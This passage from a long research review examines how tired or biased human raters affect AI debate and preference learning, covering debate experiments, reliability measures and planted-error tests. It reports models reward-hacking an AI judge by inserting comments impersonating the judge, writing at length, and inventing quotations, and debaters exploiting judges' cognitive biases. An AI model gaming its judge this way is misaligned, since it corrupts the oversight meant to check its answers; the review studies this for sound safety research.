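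Suppose there are 1,000 equally common leaf questions and ε is 2%, so Bob can overwrite up to 20 answers. If Alice has a true claim that rests on one chain of 15 steps, Bob overwrites the answer at one step and wins. If she has 30 separate arguments, each sufficient and each resting on a different question, Bob can overwrite only 20 of the answers and she wins. If the person is wrong on at most 20 questions, Bob can correct every wrong answer that a false claim relies on, so the claim fails.

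Now suppose that a long shift doubles the person's wrong answers to 40. With the limit still at 2%, Alice could support a false claim with 40 separate arguments, each resting on one wrong answer. Bob can correct 20 of them, so the false claim wins. Raising the limit to 4% closes this gap, but Bob can then also spoil all 30 arguments for the true claim. Tired judges would therefore cost the developer something either way, in false claims accepted or in true claims rejected. (All these numbers are illustrative, as nobody has run the protocol with tired people.)

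Irving's model assumes that a person's answer depends only on the question, but a tired person's answer also depends on when someone asks. A developer could treat the same question at 9 a.m. and at 6 p.m. as two questions. But if a fifth of all questions arrive in the evening and tiredness affects the answers to most of those, a 2% limit is far too small.

Bob's choice of which questions to mark is far too large to write down, so Irving freezes a copy of Bob at the start and calls it Cliff. When a question comes up, Cliff decides whether to reject it, and the protocol then resets him so that he carries nothing over. The protocol also samples questions to check that he doesn't reject too many. Irving concedes that Cliff would need to have worked out a lot in advance, which could be very hard. With limits on computing power, the method may also protect only against errors that someone could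 describe efficiently.

### The questions that debaters choose

An error rate means little unless we know which questions it covers. Irving distinguishes the questions people normally receive from those they receive at the end of debates between trained debaters. The two sets could be very different, because a losing debater has an incentive to steer towards a question the person will get wrong.

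Suppose a person errs on 2% of ordinary questions, and trained debaters are 33 times as likely to raise a question on which the person errs as any other. Then the person is wrong on 40% of the questions they actually face:

(0.02 × 33) / (0.02 × 33 + 0.98) = 0.40

The factor of 33 is invented for illustration, and nobody has measured it. But it shows why a good score on ordinary questions is weak evidence about performance in debate. If tiredness raised the error rate on ordinary questions from 2% to 4%, and the debaters found the new errors as easily as the old, the error rate in debate would rise from 40% to 58%. Because judges would then be wrong more often than right, taking a majority vote would make the verdicts worse.

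In debate, training may favour arguments that exploit a judge's fatigue. If long, intricate arguments won more often because some judges were tired, training would produce more of them, even if the debaters had no notion of fatigue. This selection doesn't occur in preference learning when a vendor sends raters a fixed batch of comparisons, where fatigue affects whichever pairs happen to arrive late in the day.

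According to Irving, one advantage of debate is that developers can always observe which questions trained debaters raise, so they could test people on those, whereas they may not know the distribution of ordinary questions.

### Can anyone measure ε?

Wei Dai, a commenter on the post, objected that no experiment can verify ε, because many important questions have no known answers to check the person's against. Irving replied that in some cases people can get more accurate answers by spending more, for example on larger teams with more expertise and time. Comparing these answers with the ordinary ones gives some idea of ε, provided the developer knows the right distribution of questions, which is hard.

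He also offered a fallback. A developer working on a task such as AI safety research could raise ε until the protocol begins to obstruct progress, then lower it a little. He said this option was not "amazing". Its weakness is that it finds the largest error allowance that still lets the work progress, which may be smaller than the number of errors people make.

Irving's first reply works better for fatigue than for human error in general. Researchers can measure how much more often tired judges disagree with a careful, rested panel than rested judges do, even without knowing the true answer. This would show how much ε changes over a shift, but it would miss errors that the panel shares with the judges, so the level of ε would remain uncertain.

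Another objection under the post concerns which questions Bob can mark. In its example, the person is replaced by a perfect device that can tell whether any computer program will eventually stop, and the debate is about one program. If ε is a fraction of all possible programs, the questions relevant to this one are such a small share that Bob could overwrite every useful answer. Alice would then lose even if she were right, unless she could prove her case without the device. The comment assumes that Bob chooses after learning the topic, as he does in Irving's version with Cliff.

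### Experiments with human judges

Experiments can test the premise that truth has the advantage, and the first results were discouraging. In 2022 Alicia Parrish and colleagues found that debates of one or two rounds did not help people answer hard reading-comprehension questions. A year later Julian Michael and colleagues let the debaters read a story that the judge could not see. Debate then did better than consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for one answer, right or wrong, and the judge asks questions. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), by Akbir Khan and colleagues, used the same arrangement with AI debaters and science-fiction stories. Its human judges were more accurate than its AI judges under every protocol.

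In these experiments the debaters know something the judge doesn't, so almost any honest quotation helps. Judges who already hold an opinion are a harder case. Rahman and colleagues tested this in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025), using factual claims about COVID-19 and judges whose beliefs about the disease were either mainstream or sceptical. Debate led to more accurate judgements than consultancy. The gain was largest, at 15.2%, for judges with mainstream beliefs, although the sceptics presumably needed correcting most.

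Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) focused on prior beliefs in a larger study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*. They recruited 507 people as judges and chose ten scientific and technological topics that few of them would know, such as mirror life (hypothetical organisms built from mirror-image molecules). About half the judges began with a false general belief about their topic. Each judge chose between two specific statements, read one debate or took part in one consultancy, then chose again. Both debaters were copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and each had three turns of at most 100 words.

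| What the judges did | Correct before | Correct after the debate or advice | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questioned one adviser | 51.3% | 48.8% | – |
| Read a debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | – |
| Read a debate, then answered about a related subtopic | 50.6% | 58.4% | – |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with other people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Read a debate, then discussed it with two AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
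| Voted as a group after reading | 43.1% | 62.5% | – |
| Voted as a group, weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | – |

Plain debate and the two kinds of voting produced statistically significant gains. The voting results reuse answers from the debate and discussion groups, and count group decisions instead of individual ones.

After the debate, the number of judges who answered correctly rose from 38 to 53 out of 92 (41.3% to 57.6%). If the debate had only unsettled the judges and made them guess again, about half would have been right, which would account for more than half of the gain. With 92 judges, 57.6% is not reliably better than guessing. The weighted vote is better evidence that the debates conveyed something true, because it was right in 65.3% of group decisions, which is harder to attribute to luck.

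Discussion added almost nothing once people had read the debate. AI panels did worse. Carro and colleagues told copies of Claude Sonnet 4 to hold a true or false belief about the topic, and reading a debate moved them further towards that belief. Accuracy rose from 91.4% to 93.4% among those given true beliefs and fell from 13.1% to 8.1% among those given false ones. The human judges corrected false beliefs more often than they abandoned true ones. Increasing the AI panel from three judges to seven produced no significant improvement. Carro and colleagues wrote the statements themselves and did not have experts check them. The debaters argued fixed positions, so no one was searching for the judges' weak points.

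### When a debater exploits the judge

Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, tested how much rhetoric can change a verdict. AI debaters argued over who committed the crime in four detective stories with known solutions. In most of the 68 dialogues, one side tried to exploit a known weakness in human judgement, for example by repeating an early piece of information, using a logical fallacy, adding jargon or writing more. That side sometimes accused the real culprit and sometimes an innocent suspect. Each of 369 people judged one debate.

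The techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them. In an evenly balanced case, that side would win about 59% of the time instead of 50%. In training, using the techniques would increase a debater's reward by about 0.09 per debate, whether or not the debater was telling the truth. Each technique's effect was between 7.1 and 11.1 points, but none was statistically significant alone.

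Only 30% of the judges correctly identified the side that was using a technique. Those who did were less likely to choose that side (48% against 63%), though people who had already decided against a side may also have found its tactics easier to notice. Liu and colleagues kept only dialogues in which the technique had swayed at least one of six AI models, so rhetoric that hasn't been screened this way could have a smaller average effect. But a debater trained against real judges could find more effective techniques.

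Judges were right 63% of the time when the side accusing the culprit spoke first, and 41% when it spoke second. That side always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two. The gap could therefore arise because the stories in which it spoke first were easier, rather than because of speaking order.

A judge can also fail by trusting the AI too much. *Confirmation Bias* (Recchia, Mangat and colleagues, 2026) reports a preliminary experiment in which 192 people used a chatbot to help them answer difficult questions that each had two possible answers. Those who also read a one-turn argument for each side were right 73% of the time, and the others 69%. The chatbot alone was right 75% of the time, so even the people who read the arguments did no better than if they had accepted its answer.

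In the main study, 106 freelancers researched the chatbot's answers online and grew more confident even in the wrong ones. Recchia and colleagues suspect that some earlier successes came from people simply answering when sure and deferring to the model otherwise. That works only while the model is usually right, and it provides no check on a model more capable than its judge.

### Training against an AI judge

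In most of this work, people judged debates between models that learned nothing from the verdicts. In August 2026, Google DeepMind instead trained a model through debate, with an AI judge. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) used mathematics problems with known answers to see when the judge was wrong, but kept the answers out of the debate training. Alice solves a problem, Bob criticises the solution, and a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, decides whether Alice is correct. The judge votes eight times. Alice's reward is the share of votes in her favour, and Bob's is the rest.

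For comparison, they trained Alice without Bob. Her reward kept rising while her accuracy peaked and then fell. She learned to insert comments written as if by the judge, and 30% of the way through training, she was impersonating the judge or a critic in about 90% of her answers. Taking eight votes from the judge model did not prevent this, because the same trick fooled it each time.

With Bob, her accuracy peaked at 74.7% and then held steady. It reached 72.6% without him, and a model trained on the answer key reached 77.3%, so debate closed about 45% of the gap. Kenton and colleagues consider the stability more important than the two extra points, because a developer without an answer key cannot tell when to stop training.

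Bob also hacked the judge. In early runs he wrote at great length and won almost every debate, and accuracy fell sharply, so Kenton and colleagues had to limit his critiques to 150 words. He still used bold type and capital letters, and he invented quotations when the judge was deliberately weakened. Kenton and colleagues think hacking is probably the default outcome of debate training unless developers restrict the players.

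These results fit the concern about chosen questions. The judge's parameters never changed, yet its verdicts grew less accurate as Alice learned what it would accept. Its written reasoning also shrank from about 3,000 words to 500. The arguments it was reading caused these changes, though an observer could easily have mistaken them for fatigue. A developer who sees human judges getting quicker and less careful during training would have to distinguish the effects of tiredness from those of changes in the arguments.

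### The human part that remains

With an AI judge, the reward no longer comes from a person who may be tired, but people are still involved in the process. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, the team's blog post about the work, Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that people would design the rules of the debate, audit the results and revise the protocol. They argue that people could not keep up with the judging anyway, because a single attempt at a long task can run to millions of tokens. The quality of the arguments also limits what any judge can achieve, since Michael and colleagues' debates helped judges when the debaters were strong humans but not when they were GPT-4.

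The word limit is a small example of how debate depends on people, who noticed that Bob was winning too much and changed the rules. In mathematics they could confirm the problem with an answer key, but there is no answer key for research strategy or the quality of an essay. Brown-Cohen and Kenton suggest using a more powerful AI judge as a stand-in for the truth, but that judge may share errors with the weaker one. Without such a judge, someone has to read the transcripts.

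Auditing transcripts is monotonous, and people become less vigilant during monotonous work. AISI raises this concern about people who audit AI agents, who by default might see almost entirely harmless activity. An audit error also affects more than one verdict, because a missed flaw in the rules affects every debate held under them.

### Fatigue and mood in these experiments

None of these experiments set out to vary the judge's fatigue or mood, and most were poorly suited to showing an effect by accident. Carro and colleagues and Liu and colleagues had each person judge one debate, which prevents one debate from influencing the next but also prevents the build-up of work that would tire a judge. Liu and colleagues planned 15-minute sessions, paid a bonus for a correct verdict, and excluded 31 of 400 people for failing a check on the story or reading faster than 400 words a minute. Carro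 and colleagues kept turns short to hold people's attention. These are sensible choices for testing debate, but they leave out tired judges, such as those a developer might have at the end of an eight-hour shift.

The freelancers in Recchia and colleagues' study each answered 48 questions over several weeks. A decline might appear in such a record, but the study compared two kinds of help. It does cite a research review in which people defer to machines more when they are under mental load, which is indirect evidence. One hypothesis is that, if this also holds for judges of debate, tiredness would push them towards whichever side sounded more like an expert.

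The closest these experiments come to a tired judge is a weakened AI judge. Kenton and colleagues switched off its step-by-step reasoning and limited its visible response to fewer than 50 words. Without a critic, Alice hacked this judge sooner than the normal one. One critique helped, and letting Alice reply to it brought her accuracy almost back to the level she reached with the normal judge and one critique. A person who has stopped reasoning carefully late in the day might also benefit from another round of argument, but reading it could tire them further.

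*A Data Blueprint for Adjudicating AI Debate*, by Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, sets out what researchers should record about each debate, including the order of speeches, the evidence, and the judge's reasons and expertise. It lists five biases to study, from anchoring to framing effects, but none concerns the judge's hours, tiredness or mood.

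## How dependence on raters is measured

Almost none of the experiments described so far recorded how tired or upset their raters were, so researchers who suspect an effect have to infer it from three other measures. Agreement between raters compares different people's judgements of the same item. Test–retest agreement compares one person's judgements of the same item at different times. A trained model's dependence on its raters is how much the model changes when their judgements change. These measures can give different results, because raters may still agree closely after they have all changed their standards at once, and a small change in the labels may change a model a lot.

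### Agreement and test–retest

Researchers usually correct agreement between raters for chance. If two raters each prefer the first response in a pair half the time, they would agree on 50% of pairs by chance. If they agree on 80%, Cohen's kappa is 0.6, because the 30 points above chance are 0.6 of the 50 points between chance and full agreement. Krippendorff's alpha works on the same principle but allows for many raters, missing ratings and graded scales.

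Raters can be consistent with themselves while disagreeing with one another. For *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026), annotators rated the similarity of pairs of AI responses on a five-point scale. Alpha was 0.61 for similarity of form but only 0.33 for similarity of meaning. The annotators later saw some pairs again with the responses in reverse order, and every repeat rating was within one point of the original. Random ratings would come that close only about half the time. The annotators apparently had stable but different ideas of what it means for two texts to mean the same thing, so collecting more ratings from each of them would not resolve the disagreement.

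Choices between AI responses seem less stable. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) asked people to compare two answers to questions from their own ChatGPT history, where one answer drew on personal information about them. Ten people repeated some of the comparisons three days later, without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer in 51 of 75 cases (68%). The rate was 73.9% when they had first rated one answer much better and 58.6% when they had rated it only slightly better.

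A simple model shows how much noise this implies. If a rater picks the answer they usually favour with probability q each time, independently, the chance of the same choice twice is

q² + (1 − q)²

This equals 0.68 when q is 0.8, so about one label in five would go against the rater's own usual preference. The model assumes that every pair is equally hard and that no rater's opinion changed over the three days. The sample is also small. Even if the estimate is right, it doesn't show whether the raters lacked a settled view or were in a different condition the second time.

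Stability can also differ between parts of a single task. In *Boundaries Agree, Labels Do Not* (Shvets, 2026), one expert divided three Sumerian myths into segments and labelled each segment's function, then repeated the task months later. The expert put the boundaries in much the same places but labelled the segments differently. Shvets suggests that if supposedly human labels are as stable as the boundaries, they may have come from a model. This idea is tentative because the study had only one human reader, but it is a reason to question very high test–retest scores from a vendor whose staff could be using chatbots.

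### Raters who change together

In *Creation of the Estonian Subjectivity Dataset*, two annotators scored 250 texts a second time. Their new scores correlated more with each other (0.678) than with their own earlier scores (0.579 and 0.419). The annotators may have come to understand the task in the same way. However, they had first scored some of these texts more than 50 points apart, and gaps that large often involve one-off mistakes that a second attempt would correct. A researcher who saw only the second round would find good agreement and not know that the scores had changed.

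An invented example makes the problem easier to see. Two raters score a long answer and a short answer out of 10, once in the morning and once in the evening:

| | Rater 1, morning | Rater 2, morning | Rater 1, evening | Rater 2, evening |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long answer | 8 | 7 | 6 | 5 |
| Short answer | 6 | 5 | 7 | 6 |

Two raters comparing the same two answers may both prefer the longer one in the morning and the shorter one in the evening. They agree with each other at both times, but each contradicts their own earlier choice. A developer who collects all the labels in the evening and checks only whether raters agree with each other will not detect this shared shift.

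Testing a reward model on labels from the same raters doesn't reveal it either. *Principled Evaluation with Human Labels* (Resnick, Kong and colleagues, 2021) gives an example of how far such a test can mislead. Suppose human labels are right on 90% of items. A perfect classifier would match them 90% of the time, but so would one that is right on only 80% of items, if it copied all the raters' mistakes and made an equal number of its own. A reward model learns from raters' labels, so it is likely to copy some of their mistakes. The paper adds that labels can pass the usual thresholds for agreement and still give misleading scores.

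### Splitting up the variation

Generalizability theory, a method from educational testing, divides the variation in a set of scores into parts that come from the items, the raters, the rating occasions, and combinations of these. The eight invented scores average 6.25. Scores for the long answer average 0.25 above this, rater 1's scores 0.5 above, and morning scores 0.25 above. Adding these differences to the average predicts a score of 7.25 for rater 1's morning judgement of the long answer, but the actual score is 8.

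The remaining 0.75 is the interaction between the answer and the time of day. For both raters, the long answer scores 0.75 higher than predicted in the morning and 0.75 lower in the evening. The squared effects are 0.0625 for the answer, 0.25 for the rater, 0.0625 for the time of day and 0.5625 for the interaction. They add up to 0.9375, the total variance of the eight scores. The interaction accounts for 60% of that variance.

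| Source of variation | What it means here | Share in the example | What researchers need to estimate it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Item | One answer is better for all raters at all times | 6.7% | Several raters who judge the same items |
| Rater | One rater is more severe | 26.7% | Rater identifiers and shared items |
| Occasion | All scores are lower in the evening | 6.7% | Timestamps, and anchor items on every occasion |
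| Item × rater | A rater has a lasting taste for one answer | 0% | The same rater and item on several occasions |
| Item × occasion | Everyone's taste changes in the same way | 60% | Several raters who judge the same items on each occasion |
| Rater × occasion | One rater has a harsh evening | 0% | Identifiers, timestamps and items repeated across occasions |
| All three together, plus one-off slips | One rater misreads one answer once | 0% | Repeats within a single occasion |

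An anchor item has a known or agreed answer, and researchers give it to different raters at different times to detect changes in judgement. A pair of identical responses is a simple anchor because the correct similarity rating is obvious. To detect a growing preference for short answers, though, the anchors would have to include pairs in which the longer answer is clearly better.

If the raters in the example had worked only in the morning, the interaction with time would have been counted in the first row of the table. The long answer would appear two points better, and the analysis would attribute the entire gap to quality. Leaving out the evening therefore makes the raters look more reliable. Many studies have no term for time. *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025), for instance, separates students, tasks and raters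 (two human and seven AI), but not occasions.

A relative coefficient counts only errors that involve the thing being rated, whereas an absolute coefficient also counts errors that move all scores together (*Language-model ratings of depression reflect the rater more than the patient*, 2026). If tiredness took half a point off every answer, it would lower the absolute coefficient and leave the relative one unchanged. The relative coefficient is enough for preference labels, because such a shift cancels when a rater compares two answers, but not when a developer acts on the score itself, for example by blocking every prompt with a harm rating above 50.

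The last row of the table is the hardest to estimate. *Evaluating Nonuniform Dependability Across Response Conditions* (2026) analysed 14,400 essay scores from automated systems, with one score for every combination of conditions. It could not separate the highest-order interaction from plain error, because that takes at least two scores per combination. With human raters, this means asking for the same judgement twice on one occasion, and they may remember their first answer.

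Existing preference data usually lacks the records needed to measure how labels depend on raters. According to Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, timestamps are often available and rater identifiers only sometimes, while information about breaks, workload and earlier content is usually missing. Timestamps can show that labels changed in a given month, but without rater identifiers, nobody can tell whether the raters changed their minds or the vendor replaced them.

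### Whether a label records a preference

Variance analysis assumes that a label measures something. Ghafouri and colleagues argue that researchers should check this first, and distinguish four kinds of response. A non-attitude is an answer from someone with no opinion. A constructed preference is made up on the spot from whatever stands out, so it changes when something else stands out. For example, one person gave 87 and then 54 to the same neutral answer about whether Kanye West is a good role model. A measurement artefact comes from the rating task, as when someone gave 47 and then 1 to a response that merely repeated the user's question. Only the fourth kind, a genuine preference, should fully count as a record of what the rater values.

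They propose four tests of consistency:

- **Temporal consistency:** the rater gives the same item a similar score at another time. Failure suggests a non-attitude.
- **Framing consistency:** the rater gives similar scores to the same question in different words. Failure suggests a constructed preference.
- **Order consistency:** the rater makes the same choice when the responses swap places. Failure suggests a rater who is taking shortcuts.
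- **Cross-item consistency:** the rater's scores fit together across items that concern the same value.

A rater can pass all four checks and still judge the wrong quality. Someone who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will be consistent, but will disagree with a rater who takes it to mean "emotionally supportive". Detecting this requires interviews or comparisons between groups of raters.

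The temporal test produced the 44 contradictory repeats in PRISM described earlier. The framing test used harm ratings from 100 people in PluriHarms. Ghafouri and colleagues found seven pairs of similar prompts and judged that three pairs made the same request in different words. Of the 281 paired ratings for these three, 70.8% were within 15 points of each other, but 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One person gave 100 to one version of a request about overriding a nuclear reactor's safety systems and 0 to the other.

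The test depends on the prompts being equivalent, and one researcher made that judgment. On the reactor pair, the average rating was 79.6 for one wording and 64.7 for the other. One version mentions ignoring alarms, and raters may reasonably have found it worse. In the other four pairs, one prompt was meant to be more harmful, and only 7.9% of the paired ratings clearly reversed the expected order.

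Ghafouri and colleagues say that the median PRISM rater gave conflicting scores on 56.4% of similar pairs, though only 20% of near-identical exchanges had conflicting scores. The higher figure appears to come from a much larger set of about 44,000 pairs with similar prompts. Two different answers to the same prompt can deserve different scores, so many of these conflicts may be ordinary judgements of quality.

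### What the harm ratings show

The most consequential result in the paper concerns what happens when a developer drops inconsistent raters. Ghafouri and colleagues sorted the PluriHarms prompts into 36 themes, such as privacy and self-harm. For each rater and theme with at least five prompts, they calculated

inconsistency = variance of the rater's scores within the theme / variance expected in random sets of the same rater's scores

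A value far below 1 means the rater gave similar scores to prompts on the same theme, while a value near 1 means knowing the theme doesn't help predict the score. The raters were then split at the median. The more consistent half gave harm ratings 13.2 points higher than the other half, the gap reported earlier. Filtering changed 18.6% of majority verdicts in simulated panels of five raters, with a rating of 50 as the dividing line.

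The abstract describes the 13.2 points as the change in the average rating due to filtering, but it is the gap between the average ratings of the two halves of the raters. If the halves contributed equally many ratings, dropping one would move the overall average by half the gap, about 6.6 points. The basis of the 18.6% is also unclear. The appendix counts 17 changed verdicts when only the consistent half votes and 11 when only the inconsistent half does. Some prompts will have ratings close to 50, so their verdicts might change if a developer dropped any half of the raters. The natural comparison would be to drop a random half many times and count the changed verdicts.

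The measure compares a rater's scores on different prompts within a theme, not repeated judgements of one prompt. Suppose a rater gives 10 to a harmless question about how schools keep records and 90 to a request for a named child's details. Both concern privacy, so this rater looks inconsistent. Someone who gave 60 to both would look consistent while ignoring an important difference.

### Error or minority view

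If consistent raters are also stricter, filtering out inconsistent raters changes the balance of opinion in the data. Suppose 60 of 100 raters are strict and 40 are permissive, and the inconsistent half contains 30 permissive raters and 20 strict ones. Dropping that half leaves 40 strict raters and 10 permissive ones, so the permissive share falls from 40% to 20%. This improves the data if the dropped permissive ratings were careless, but if they were considered judgements, the developer has removed most of a minority view.

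In PluriHarms, raters' characteristics barely predicted who was inconsistent, so filtering out inconsistent raters would probably not exclude an identifiable social group. But inconsistent raters tended to give lower harm ratings on average (a correlation of −0.65), so filtering does favour raters who see more harm. Part of this correlation may be arithmetic, as noted earlier. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering improves a reward model.

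Whether disagreement between raters is error depends partly on the question. Resnick and colleagues contrast tumours, which are present or absent whatever radiologists think, with jokes, which raters can find funny or not without being wrong. For questions with no objective answer, they recommend scoring a classifier against each rater separately and averaging the scores, because comparing it with a majority vote discards the minority's ratings. Many judgements about AI responses fall between these cases. A false statement about a medicine's dose is an error, but how blunt a refusal should be is largely a matter of taste.

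Repeating an item is a better test of a rater's consistency than measuring variation within a theme. A person who rates a prompt at 20 in June and 25 in July has a permissive view of it, but one who rates it at 20 and then 80 has not shown a stable view. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15–20 repeats per person. In their example, repeating 5% of the items adds $250 to a budget of $5,000.

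Twenty repeats are enough to spot a rater who answers at random, but too few for finer distinctions. If a rater's true test–retest agreement is 70%, an estimate from 20 repeats will typically be off by about 10 percentage points. Repeats half an hour apart mostly test a rater in the same state, so a developer looking for fatigue should show the same items at the start and end of a shift and record which way the choices change.

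### Auditing a finished model

Outsiders rarely see these records, but they can test the finished model. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk designed an audit for this purpose. Their planned pilot on the Tulu 3 models uses 200 prompts in four categories and collects at least five answers to each under a fixed system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. A second run without those instructions shows how much of the tone comes from them.

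The auditor looks for a pattern that Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk call "survival level emotional authenticity". Its parts are the early, unconditional validation that the pilot measures, mirroring of the user's emotional language, and a slow move to practical help. The auditor compares the answers to the distressing prompts with human replies from peer-support forums. These forums have strong norms of validation, so the comparison may understate a model's excess warmth. Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk therefore recommend adding replies closer to clinical practice.

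They make five predictions:

1. Raters increasingly prefer unconditional validation as their exposure to distressing content accumulates.
2. The pattern is strongest in a model's answers about trauma and loneliness, and weakest in its answers to neutral requests.
3. Models trained with different raters under different conditions differ most on emotional prompts and least on neutral ones.
4. On distressing prompts, affected models offer much more validation for each move towards practical help than models trained under standard conditions.
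5. On borderline safety prompts, affected models tend to offer support where others give a formulaic refusal.

They test these predictions against the same rival explanation as in the pilot, a general rise in friendliness. Only the first prediction is directly about raters, and outsiders cannot test it. Testing the third, fourth and fifth requires models whose raters are known to have worked under different conditions. An outsider with a single public model could test only the second.

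Even a clear success on the second prediction would not identify rater state as the cause. In the earlier example, strained raters raised the average preference for the warmer response from 50% to 53%. If no rater were strained but the vendor's instructions led everyone to choose the warmer response 53% of the time, the reward model would learn the same gap of 0.12 and lead to the same policy. The model's answers therefore cannot show whether strain or the instructions caused the shift.

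Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk acknowledge other possible causes of an emotional tone, including deliberate design, features such as voice, and changes made after preference training. A developer might well ask for extra warmth on questions about grief but not on tax questions, which would produce the predicted difference between prompts.

Rater records could allow a stronger test. The hypothesis would gain support if raters' preferences drifted within sessions, or if several raters' preferences shifted at the same time after a surge in distressing prompts. In either case, the change would have to remain after controlling for topic, model version and new instructions. Stable preferences under the same checks would count against the hypothesis. Establishing a cause would still require the controlled experiment described earlier. The audit also covers only emotional tone, so it would miss a shift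 towards short answers among tired raters.

### Planting a known error

An experimenter can avoid the problem of unknown causes by creating the error. The proposal here is to change a known share of the human judgements according to a fixed rule, run the training again, and see how far a fixed outcome moves:

dependence = (outcome with the planted error − outcome without it) / share of human judgements changed

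Researchers can measure a model's dependence on a rater error by planting that error in a known share of the judgements used to train it. The planted error could imitate a suspected effect of fatigue, such as always choosing the shorter answer. If planting it in 5% of judgements raises the model's rate of wrong answers by 10 percentage points, the dependence is 10 divided by 5, or 2. The outcome must not come from the affected raters. It could be how often the trained model gives a short wrong answer to 1,000 questions whose correct answers are longer and already known.

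Parts of this design already exist in preference learning. In *CompassDPO* (2026), researchers randomly flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset, and every training method did worse on clean test data as the share rose. Dr.DPO, a version of DPO designed to cope with noisy labels, did best among the existing methods they compared. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) used a different model and dataset, and made some of the flips depend on the length of the responses. Once these flips affected 20% or more of the labels, Dr.DPO did worse than ordinary DPO. A method's robustness to random error is therefore weak evidence that it can handle fatigue that makes raters favour one kind of answer.

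The trained model needs to be measured as well as the raters, because training can exaggerate patterns in the labels. *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) found that superficial features of responses had an average correlation of +0.36 with trained models' preferences but −0.12 with people's.

Retraining a model for every planted error takes a lot of compute. Influence functions take less, because they estimate without retraining how a model's performance on a chosen test set would change if one training label counted slightly more. Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, flipped labels in Anthropic's helpfulness data to favour longer responses, which changed 6.56% of 15,000 labels. In a separate experiment, they flipped labels to favour flattering responses, which changed 4.17%. Influence functions detected the altered labels better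 than the other methods they tried. To find the length bias, they needed a test set of 2,629 comparisons in which the better response was concise, so the method works best for a bias that someone already suspects.

The same rule can go into each alignment method at the point where people judge:

| Method | Where the experimenter plants the error | What complicates the test |
|---|---|---|
| Preference learning | A random 5% of preference labels now favour the shorter response | The result depends on how hard reinforcement learning optimises |
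| Constitutional methods | A random 5% of helpfulness labels, and in a separate run one reworded principle out of 16 | The AI judge may not follow the principle |
| Debate | A random 5% of verdicts, throughout training, now go to the debater who wrote less | The debaters adapt to the error |

The optimisation setting has to be the same in every run because it changes the measured dependence even when the raters' error is identical. Suppose raters are evenly split between two responses, and planting the rule in 5% of labels raises the shorter response's win rate to 52.5%. Under the formulas from preference learning, this gives the shorter response a reward advantage of 0.10. A policy that started out neutral would then choose it 52.5% of the time at a drift penalty λ of 1, and 73% of the time at λ = 0.1. The dependence is 0.5 in the first case and 4.6 in the second.

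In a constitutional method, the reworded principle might tell the judge to prefer the briefer answer. Rewording one of 16 principles changes 6.25% of the list, a similar share to the 5% of labels. But changing 5% of the helpfulness comparisons in the work of Bai and colleagues would alter about 6,800 labels, while changing the principle takes one sentence. Experimenters should therefore report the number of altered judgements as well as the share.

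The effect of the planted error will depend on the judge. *From Constitutions to Control* (2026) describes a reward model trained on the preferences of Gemma, Google's open model family, which judged responses by Claude's constitution. The reward model rewarded sycophancy, even though the constitution explicitly discourages it. If a judge already departs from its principles, a small planted error may have little effect for reasons unrelated to the human part of the method. Running the same test with two different judges would help separate the judge's influence from that of the human part.

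In debate, the planted verdicts have to continue throughout training. If the debater who writes less wins 5% of debates automatically and half of the rest, it earns on average 0.05 more reward per debate than its opponent. The debaters can respond by writing less and less, so the effect may grow in a way that a fixed batch of labels wouldn't allow. This is a prediction. In the closest existing experiment, Kenton and colleagues weakened their AI judge but did not plant a specific error. Their mathematics problems would suit the test because the answers are known. The experimenter should measure the outcome at several points in training, because a single reading at the end could miss an effect that peaked earlier.

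All three tests need the same controls. One is a run with an equal number of random errors, to separate the effect of the rule from that of noisier labels. Another is several runs with no planted error, because two models trained on the same labels can differ by chance. The tests also need an outcome that doesn't change easily with small changes in the data. *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences* (2025) reports that removing two votes, or 0.003% of the data, changed which model ranked first on Chatbot Arena. Using the ranking of two nearly tied models as the outcome would therefore greatly exaggerate the measured dependence.

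Planting an error in the ratings measures how sensitive a method is to that error, but not how often real raters make it. Estimating the actual damage requires a second measurement, such as how much more often raters choose the shorter answer on anchor items at the end of a shift. Multiplying the two gives a rough estimate when the error is small. With larger errors, the relationship may not be linear, so the experimenter should test several error rates, such as 1%, 5% and 20%. Real errors also cluster, so the experimenter should plant them where the timestamps suggest they occur. If tired raters handle mostly medical questions, for example, planting errors evenly across topics would understate the harm to medical answers.

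## How rater errors are corrected

Each correction for rater error depends on an assumption about where the error comes from. Adjusting for severity assumes that a strict rater marks everything down by about the same amount. Giving some labels less weight assumes that someone can tell which labels to distrust. Scheduling rest breaks assumes that rest will restore the rater's judgement. If the assumption is wrong, the correction may do nothing, and some corrections can increase the error.

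### Adjusting for strict raters

Exam boards have long had to deal with strict and lenient markers. One of their standard tools is the many-facet Rasch model, a version of the model that Sunkavalli used to compare AI judges. Casabianca and Beiting-Parrish (2026), in *Correcting Human Labels for Rater Effects in AI Evaluation*, apply it to people's ratings of AI outputs. It gives the odds that a rater awards a score of k rather than the score just below it:

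ln(chance of score k / chance of score k − 1) = quality − difficulty − severity − threshold

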